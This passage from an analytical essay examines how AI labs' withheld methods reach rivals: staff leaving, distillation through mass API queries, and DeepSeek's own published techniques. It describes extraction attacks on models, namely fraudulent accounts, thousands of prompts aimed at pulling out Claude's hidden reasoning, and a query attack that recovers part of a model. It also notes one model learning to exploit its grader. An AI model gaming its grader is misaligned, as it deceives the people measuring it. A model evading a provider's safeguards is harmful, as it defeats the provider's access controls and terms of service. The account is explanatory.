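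Lin assumed for the sake of argument that xAI's allegations were true and held that they still gave no grounds for blaming OpenAI, so her ruling does not show that nothing leaked. Beck Reed Riden points out that the earlier order against Li had made xAI's case harder, because he never started work at OpenAI and so could not have used anything there.

Even if the case had gone ahead, xAI would have struggled to show that a particular secret had shaped a particular model. In ordinary trade-secret cases the evidence can be obvious, as when a competitor suddenly starts calling the victim's customers. Courts sometimes also infer copying from speed. In 2019 a California judge granted an injunction to WeRide, a self-driving car company, partly because a former executive's new firm had shown advanced driving only ten weeks after he left. WeRide's expert thought independent development in that time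 was impossible. AI companies release new capabilities so often that a suspicious jump is hard to distinguish from legitimate research progress. An American company would have even more trouble proving its case against a laboratory in Beijing, because a US court could not easily obtain the laboratory's records.

### Researchers who went to China

Chinese companies have hired senior people from American laboratories. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher who worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before leaving for Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. These moves are not evidence that either man took anything confidential. But a research leader decides which experiments get chips, and could hardly avoid drawing on what he saw succeed and fail at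 his previous employer.

How often departing staff take a secret to China depends heavily on how many people know it. If 200 people know a method, a tenth of them change jobs each year and one in twenty of those leavers joins a Chinese company, then on average one person a year takes the method to China. If only 20 people know it, this happens once every ten years on average. These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out people at other American companies who learn the method from a new colleague. Still, a laboratory could probably make such leaks much rarer by telling fewer of its own staff, though this would hinder its research somewhat.

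DeepSeek is the best-studied test of how much a Chinese company needs staff trained in the United States, which was one possible explanation for its sudden success in early 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Zegart and Johnston of Stanford (2025), used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. It found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111, or 55 per cent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Only 49, about a quarter, had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

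A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, and finds much the same result. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. Most of the 80 are now in China. The update treats these researchers as a loss to the United States, on the grounds that they took home methods they learned there.

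However, where in the United States they had been matters a great deal to the question of secrecy. Universities publish most of their research, so someone can spend a year at one without learning a company's secrets. The 2025 list of American institutions is mostly universities and hospitals, and does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google appears once, as an author's current affiliation, so that author may have moved from DeepSeek to Google rather than the other way.

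The data are rough. The American affiliations include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. Zegart and Johnston also say that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but published profiles describe a career in China. The catalogue has probably merged some people who share a name, which would make the team look more international than it is. But a catalogue of publications can also miss the jobs that matter most here, which are those at companies that publish little.

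The headline figure, that more than half of DeepSeek's authors never left China, also mixes scientists with other staff. Nearly a quarter of the people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance. The company's core researchers have more experience abroad. Of the 28 people who worked on all five early papers and whose affiliations are known, half had spent part of their careers outside China. By the 2026 count, only ten of the 31 core researchers had spent their whole careers in China. The headline figure is therefore true of the authors as a whole but misleading about the people who probably mattered most.

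Even so, this is fairly good evidence against the idea that DeepSeek owes its success to know-how hired from American laboratories. If such know-how was decisive, it must have come through jobs the catalogue missed, or through consultants and friends who do not sign papers. The simpler explanation is that DeepSeek's engineers worked out most of what they needed from published research and their own experiments. This is a mixed result for critics of secrecy, because it makes departing staff look less important as a leak but supports the critics' broader claim that a well-resourced rival can manage without leaks. It is also weak evidence about ByteDance and Tencent, which evidently thought experienced people from American laboratories were worth hiring.

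China's government also seems to worry about the movement of AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail and releases its model weights, so if the restrictions were meant to protect its knowledge, someone in Beijing or at the company believes that its engineers know valuable things that its papers leave out.

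### Telling a new employer and telling the public

Former staff can also inform the public, as Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo did after leaving OpenAI, though neither published a training recipe.

A researcher's disclosure to a journalist is easier to detect than one to a new employer. Publication shows that someone disclosed the information, so the company only has to work out who, whereas know-how used in another company's model leaves hardly any trace. The new employer also pays a salary and may pay for lawyers, while a journalist offers neither. Taking trade secrets to a Chinese company can lead to an espionage charge, which is much more serious than a civil suit. But prosecutors need evidence that someone took a secret, and they will seldom have it if the person carried it only in memory and now lives in Shanghai.

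AI companies have also used contracts to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. It released most former staff from the promise, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret.

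People who raise concerns while still employed may fare no better. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, after he repeatedly complained about Grok's safety and shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If his account is right, colleagues with similar worries had good reason to keep quiet.

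Better legal protection for whistleblowers could reduce this imbalance. Toner told the senators that existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and that a developer can take serious risks with an AI system without breaking any law. She supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed by Senator Chuck Grassley. Federal trade-secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI company staff who warn the authorities of catastrophic dangers.

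These measures would help outsiders learn that something is wrong at a laboratory, but would do much less to reveal how it trains its models. Probably none of them would protect an engineer who had no crime or danger to report but thought the public ought to know how much compute a model had used, or which books were in its training data. The same engineer could describe that work in general terms at a job interview, and Judge Lin has held that a company does nothing wrong merely by asking.

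## What can a rival learn by querying the model?

Even if a laboratory guards its files and keeps its staff, a competitor with an account can question its model and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale, and some of the accusers say it explains much of China's recent progress.

### From probabilities to answers

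Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). To make small, cheap models that performed almost as well as large ones, they trained the small model (the student) on both the correct answers and the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) gave to every possible answer.

Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. A student that sees only the correct answer learns about Canberra. A student that sees all three numbers also learns that Sydney is the most tempting mistake. Hinton and his colleagues made the small probabilities count for more by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature. If z_i is the teacher's score for answer i, its probability is

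p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the three cities get about 69, 21 and 10 per cent. The student has probabilities of its own, q_i(T), and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −(1 − λ) Σ_i y_i log q_i(1) − λT² Σ_i p_i(T) log q_i(T)

Here y_i is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The first sum trains the student to give the correct answer, the second trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for all the answers, and λ sets the balance between them. The factor T² compensates for the second sum's weaker effect on training at high temperatures.

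A rival cannot do this with a closed commercial model, because the seller does not hand over the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A customer gets text. Distillation today therefore means writing a prompt x, collecting the teacher's answer y, and training the student to predict each word of the answer from the words before it:

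L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to text that another model wrote. The two methods can give similar results. If a rival asked the question about Australia thousands of times, Sydney would appear in about 8 per cent of the answers, and a student trained on them would learn roughly the teacher's probabilities. But the rival would have paid for thousands of answers to get information that three numbers could have provided.

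### What the answers carry

A student model trained on finished answers learns how the teacher model behaves. Worked solutions are more valuable, because a student that learns to predict the intermediate steps can use similar steps on new problems. The teacher can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic believes other laboratories wanted Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

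None of this gives the rival the teacher's weights, or the compute and training sequence that produced them. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own training, but does not let it steal a model wholesale. Asking the model how its makers trained it does not help much, because a model has no record of its training unless someone put one in its training data.

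Architecture is a partial exception. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they could recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, and so learn the models' internal width, for less than $20 in queries. They used some information about probabilities that was available through the API (the connection through which a customer's software uses a model), and OpenAI restricted access to that information after they reported the problem. The final layer is a tiny part of a model, but the models' width was a training detail that OpenAI had chosen not to publish.

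Distillation can also cause a model to misidentify itself, and some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a model trained to predict Claude's text picks up the phrases that recur in it. These responses suggest that Claude's output was in the training data, though some of it could have come from ordinary web pages. They don't show how much the data improved the model.

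A laboratory can also use a rival's model for engineering work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Alibaba's staff using Claude to help build training infrastructure and to advance research on model architecture, and SenseTime's staff using it to write the software that processed the distilled data. Claude could help with this work without revealing any of Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic could also see from the traffic some of what its competitors were building.

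### Accusations and denials

DeepSeek came under suspicion first, in 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers noticed that people allegedly connected with the company were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its restrictions and collect its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini the same month. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it published larger figures for a longer list of laboratories.

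| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
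| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought other users' transcripts |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, although they cover different periods. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, account data and similar traces, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records. Financial Express notes that the figures are the company's own assessment, not independent confirmation.

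The American government made the same accusation in April. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and that distillation was "the critical core" of how these companies develop models.

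China rejects all this. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's AI came from its own technological strength. Beijing also said that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry had not answered the specific allegations, and neither had the companies, as far as is publicly known. In July, though, a Moonshot executive said that the performance of its Kimi K3 model rested on fundamental innovations, not distillation or copying, according to a Wall Street Journal explainer in the Hindustan Times.

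Distillation is common. American developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and LawAI reports that Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it could taint a method that universities and small companies need, though he wants Chinese laboratories stopped from breaking through the protections on American APIs. The companies complain mainly about fraud and broken terms of service. Some legal specialists quoted in the Journal's explainer doubt that collecting a model's answers is theft. Toner thinks the courts might treat it as taking trade secrets if it let a rival recreate a competitor's training data.

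Anthropic sells the product that it says others are copying. It also campaigns for limits on chip exports, and its February post argued that Chinese progress did not prove those limits had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on American models. That argument would be weaker if the progress came from the Chinese laboratories' own research. The agencies are not a fully independent check, because Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities and five of the six companies the agencies name are also on Anthropic's September list. Still, three competing American companies say they have seen the same behaviour on their own systems, and the Chinese denials are general. The querying very probably took place, but its effect on the Chinese models is much less certain.

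### Teachers that arrived too late

The agencies list twelve American models from which they say DeepSeek took data "to train their R1 and V3 models", but most of the twelve were released after both. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available before the original R1.

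The list also conflicts with the agencies' own dates. They say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. These later teachers could have contributed to the updates DeepSeek made to V3 and R1 through 2025, but not to the models that shook the industry that January. News coverage in the two days after publication mentioned no correction.

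After R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models. The leading reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time was o1, but the agencies do not list it. The teacher models on their list that were old enough to have trained the original R1 were ordinary chat models. These could write out a solution step by step but did not have the long, self-correcting reasoning for which R1 became known. The advisory therefore does not support OpenAI's claim, though the claim may still be true.

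The agencies' passage on Moonshot raises similar doubts. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. The United States had export controls on Fable 5 until 30 June, and Moonshot had released K3 by the end of July. Anthropic's September report attributes large campaigns to Moonshot but describes them as aimed mainly at Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

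These look like errors in compiling the advisory and do not show that the underlying intelligence is wrong. But the agencies published no evidence beyond such lists, so readers have little else to use in judging how carefully the agencies worked.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The fees for distilled data would have been modest in any case. At $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about what OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o's output, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies had spent on building the teacher models.

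### How much the answers help

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 2,000 tokens, they totalled 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Lambert assumed longer exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for programming tasks, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

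Distilled text matters more than its share of a model's total training text suggests. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of general text and then refine it on a much smaller set of good examples, and distilled answers belong mostly in the second stage. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for this stage of its own model, Olmo 3. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to matter. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and probably the work of a small team.

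The September figures are too large to dismiss. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 0.3 trillion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, or 3.8 trillion at 25,000. But not all the exchanges became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Token totals also count the same text many times in long programming sessions, because the customer's software typically resends the earlier conversation with every request.

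Experiments suggest that training on a few well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), picked 1,000 hard questions, collected reasoning that a Gemini model had written out for each, and trained an open Alibaba model on them for less than half an hour. The model's score in an American mathematics competition for schools rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the model had probably learned most of it in its original training and learned from the examples to work through a problem at length.

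DeepSeek has published a more direct comparison, using R1 as the teacher. Its researchers put one copy of a mid-sized Alibaba model through large-scale reinforcement learning and trained another on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent on the same competition, and the copy trained on the examples scored nearly 73 per cent. The researchers concluded that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own trial and error, but that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

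These results are strong evidence that distillation can noticeably improve a model. But both student models were much smaller than a leading model, and both teachers' reasoning was visible, which is no longer true of Claude's or GPT's. Nobody has published a comparable test of how much Claude's answers improved Kimi or Qwen. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it has released no figures.

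The main reason to expect distillation to have a smaller effect on leading models is the growth of reinforcement learning. The student has to make its own attempts at each problem, and Lambert says that producing them takes most of the compute. A teacher can supply starting examples, but the student's developer has to provide the compute for those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils, likewise argues that distilled data mostly gets a model started and that the big advances come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

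Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance. He says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that answers from some teachers make a student worse for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Distillation can still give a laboratory a quick start in a field where the Americans are far ahead, such as advanced physics. He and the Zyphra researcher also have an interest in the outcome, since both use distillation in their work and could suffer from a crackdown.

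Anthropic's staff rate the benefit much higher. In February Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them. In July an Anthropic executive said that distillation had cut China's lag by half, from 12–18 months to 6–9, according to the Journal's explainer. That estimate depends on how far behind China would have been without distillation, which nobody can observe, and Anthropic has not explained how it arrived at the number.

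According to the same explainer, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, and says public information does not show how much it helps. Even *The Case for Imposing Costs*, an argument for sanctions published by Just Security, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

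The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core". Those features show how much the companies wanted the data, but a company may use a source heavily because it is cheap. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese laboratories could hire experts at home to write similar material, but prefer distillation because people are slower and cost far more. If so, cutting off the supply would raise their costs without stopping them. A fair test would be whether a laboratory that lost access to American models fell behind similar ones that kept it.

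Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If this is true, anyone who tested their models through those services may sometimes have been testing Claude. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running the models themselves.

### Hidden reasoning

Publishing less about training does not prevent distillation, because a distiller can use a model's answers without knowing how the model was trained. Anthropic discloses little about its methods, yet Chinese laboratories sent Claude millions of requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Withholding methods may still hinder distillers somewhat, since they have to work out how to use the answers, and knowing the original model's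 training methods would make that easier.

Developers can try to prevent distillation by limiting who may use a model and what it shows them. Limits on users are hard to enforce while a model is on general sale. A large grey market resells access to American models in China at up to 90 per cent below official prices, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). The market's customers include students, professors and ordinary programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

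The other defence is to hide the *reasoning trace*, the long working-out that a reasoning model writes before it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it kept the raw trace from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google at first let users read Gemini's traces but later hid them, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning. Hiding the trace removes the material that distillers most want, and Lambert says examples without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

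The protection is incomplete. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the few that worked were enough for the laboratory to begin a larger campaign.

Hiding traces also hinders honest researchers. Muennighoff and colleagues could run their experiment because Gemini still showed its reasoning. Safety researchers read traces to check whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer, or whether it considered deceiving the user, and a summary may omit the relevant sentence. A university that obeys the terms of service gets only the summary, while a laboratory willing to break them may get some of the full text. Outside researchers can study complete traces from open-weight models such as R1, but their findings may not hold for Claude or GPT.

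Other defences could mislead researchers without their knowing it. The agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Developers can also vary the reasoning in those answers or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow skill, which are also typical of academic tests of what a model can do. Toner warned that measures against distillation would probably catch legitimate users. If a developer mistook a research group for a distiller, the group might publish results for a model that no ordinary customer uses. Developers could exempt researchers who register with them, but they would then choose who gets to test their models.

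## Can a rival rediscover withheld methods on its own?

A rival whose own researchers can find a withheld method does not need to steal it, hire people who know it or query the models that use it. A laboratory can do little to prevent this, because nothing has to leak. DeepSeek, which competes with American laboratories that publish little, is the best case to study because it describes its own methods in unusual detail. Outsiders can compare what it did with what it could have read.

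### How DeepSeek made training cheaper

DeepSeek combined two efficiency methods in its V2 model in May 2024 and kept both in V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024). The first, *mixture of experts*, divides most layers into many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters (learned numbers) but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so each token takes roughly as much computation as it would in a model one-eighteenth the size.

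Google researchers had published this basic design years earlier. DeepSeek's version uses more and smaller experts. Each such layer in V3 has 256 experts, from which the model picks eight for each token, plus one that handles every token. If the layer instead had 64 experts, each four times as large, and the model picked two, the size and amount of computation would be the same. But there would be only 2,016 possible pairs, compared with about 410 trillion combinations of eight experts out of 256. Small experts can therefore specialise more narrowly.

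Training tends to concentrate the work on a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty in the training loss, but the penalty makes the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the model chooses among them. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. This method takes only two sentences to explain, so it is the kind of algorithmic secret that Toner described to the senators, but DeepSeek chose to publish it.

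The other method in V2 reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. Language models use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier tokens. For each token, every "attention head" in every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key (used to find the token again) and a value (the information to retrieve). V3 has 128 heads and each list has 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store

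2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* stores a compressed summary c of the token's internal representation h, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

c = W_down h, k = W_key c, v = W_value c

The model learns the matrices W during training. For each token, each layer stores a summary of 512 numbers and another 64 that record the token's position. The total of 576 is about 57 times fewer than ordinary attention stores. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up about 512 gigabytes with ordinary attention, more than six of DeepSeek's chips can hold, and about 9 gigabytes with the compressed form.

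The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because few developers still used ordinary attention. In 2023, Google researchers had published a simpler way to save memory, in which groups of heads share their keys and values, and Meta used it in Llama 3. With eight groups, a model of V3's dimensions would store 2,048 numbers, so DeepSeek's advantage over common practice was closer to a factor of 3.6.

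DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This can in theory double the speed, but eight bits can represent at most 256 values. If one number in a large table is far bigger than the rest, scaling the whole table to fit it rounds the small numbers to almost nothing. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so an extreme value reduced precision only in its own group. They also found that their Nvidia chips added up the products of 8-bit numbers too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. They fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

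DeepSeek could hardly have copied all of this. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China with slower connections than the version sold to American laboratories. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units only to move data. A document stolen from OpenAI would have described different hardware, much as Ding's files described Google's. DeepSeek also says that V3's training had no unrecoverable loss spikes. If so, its engineers had acquired some of the tacit skill that large training runs require, most likely by doing smaller ones.

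### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of whether DeepSeek could find a particular secret than DeepSeek's efficiency methods are, because nobody outside the American laboratories knows which of those methods they already used. OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think at length, and that the results improved with more training and more thinking time. It published a few sample reasoning traces but withheld the algorithm, the data, the amount of compute and the traces behind users' own answers.

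DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, with a paper explaining how it was trained. The expanded version of Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and that o1 solved 79.2 per cent.

The method needs questions whose answers a computer can check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek collected tens of thousands of such questions and had the model attempt each one 16 times. It gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without grading the reasoning itself. It also used a minor rule to make the model mark where its reasoning began and ended.

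The training then has to make the better attempts more likely. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the program compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the rewards for G attempts are r_1 to r_G, attempt i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that four of 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct it scores +3.87, because a rare success on a hard question deserves more weight. If all 16 fail, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing from the question.

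Training adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D ]

ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Raising the probability of a good attempt or lowering that of a bad one increases J. The "clip" term removes any further gain from such a change once ρ_i has moved by more than ε, which limits how much a single batch of questions can alter the model. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

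DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024 during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Those answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages that used readable examples. R1 scored only two points higher on AIME, which suggests that reinforcement learning had supplied most of the mathematical ability. These are the company's own figures. Anyone can download the weights and test the finished models, but outsiders cannot observe the training.

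The efficiency methods also made R1-Zero's training much cheaper by reducing the memory and arithmetic needed per token. DeepSeek had to generate 16 attempts at every question, and each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens at first and twice that later. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 on top of V3 at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprinted Nature news story.

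R1 was released four months after o1, but the research behind it started before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in February, seven months before OpenAI released o1, and used it to improve a model's mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning, so DeepSeek also had a working version of R1 before January. DeepSeek was therefore well into similar work when o1 appeared, and probably needed less than four months to finish it.

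Other companies were close behind or slightly ahead. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ in November 2024, and Google released one in December. Moonshot AI published a report on Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and it claimed to match o1 without the more elaborate search and grading techniques that many researchers expected to be necessary. A leak could explain how one company caught up quickly, but it is a less convincing explanation for several, unless the secret had spread widely.

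### How independent was R1?

DeepSeek built on methods that other companies had published. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google published in 2017. It was trained to predict more than one token ahead, a method that researchers at Meta had already described. GRPO simplifies PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, by removing a second model, about as large as the one being trained, that estimates how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek found that PPO did nearly as well when carefully tuned, so GRPO reduced the computing power needed but may not have been essential to the result.

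Before they became more secretive, American laboratories had published much of what DeepSeek built on, so its case may not generalise fully. If they keep their newer ideas to themselves, a rival in 2027 will have less recent American research to work from than DeepSeek had in 2024. But Chinese companies now publish research of their own. At the end of 2025, for example, DeepSeek published a new way of connecting a model's layers that extended earlier published work from ByteDance.

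DeepSeek's failures are some of the better evidence that it had no inside information. Its researchers tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, an approach OpenAI had explored in a well-known paper, but they found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried a search method inspired by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but it did not scale up to language. Someone who knew o1's training method would not have needed to try either approach, unless o1 used them. A company could invent failures to cover a theft, but inventing them in such technical detail would be odd.

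The larger doubt is about data, because American companies and agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling their models. DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it did not include intentionally. The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models even if nobody at DeepSeek queried them.

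Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. During the review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the rebuttal was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 had shown that the published recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

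DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, not other kinds of training data or other companies' models. DeepSeek has not released the data, so the referees had to take its word. Tunstall's argument is stronger because it does not depend on DeepSeek's honesty. If other teams can get similar gains from the published method, DeepSeek could have too, whatever else it did.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to answer this doubt. It applied its method to a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so the model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After DeepSeek's training, the model solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own conventionally trained version and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not yet exist when Alibaba released the base model, it scored 18.1 per cent,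 compared with 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's version. This is good evidence that the method works without a reasoning model to imitate, though 22 per cent is far below R1's 80 per cent.

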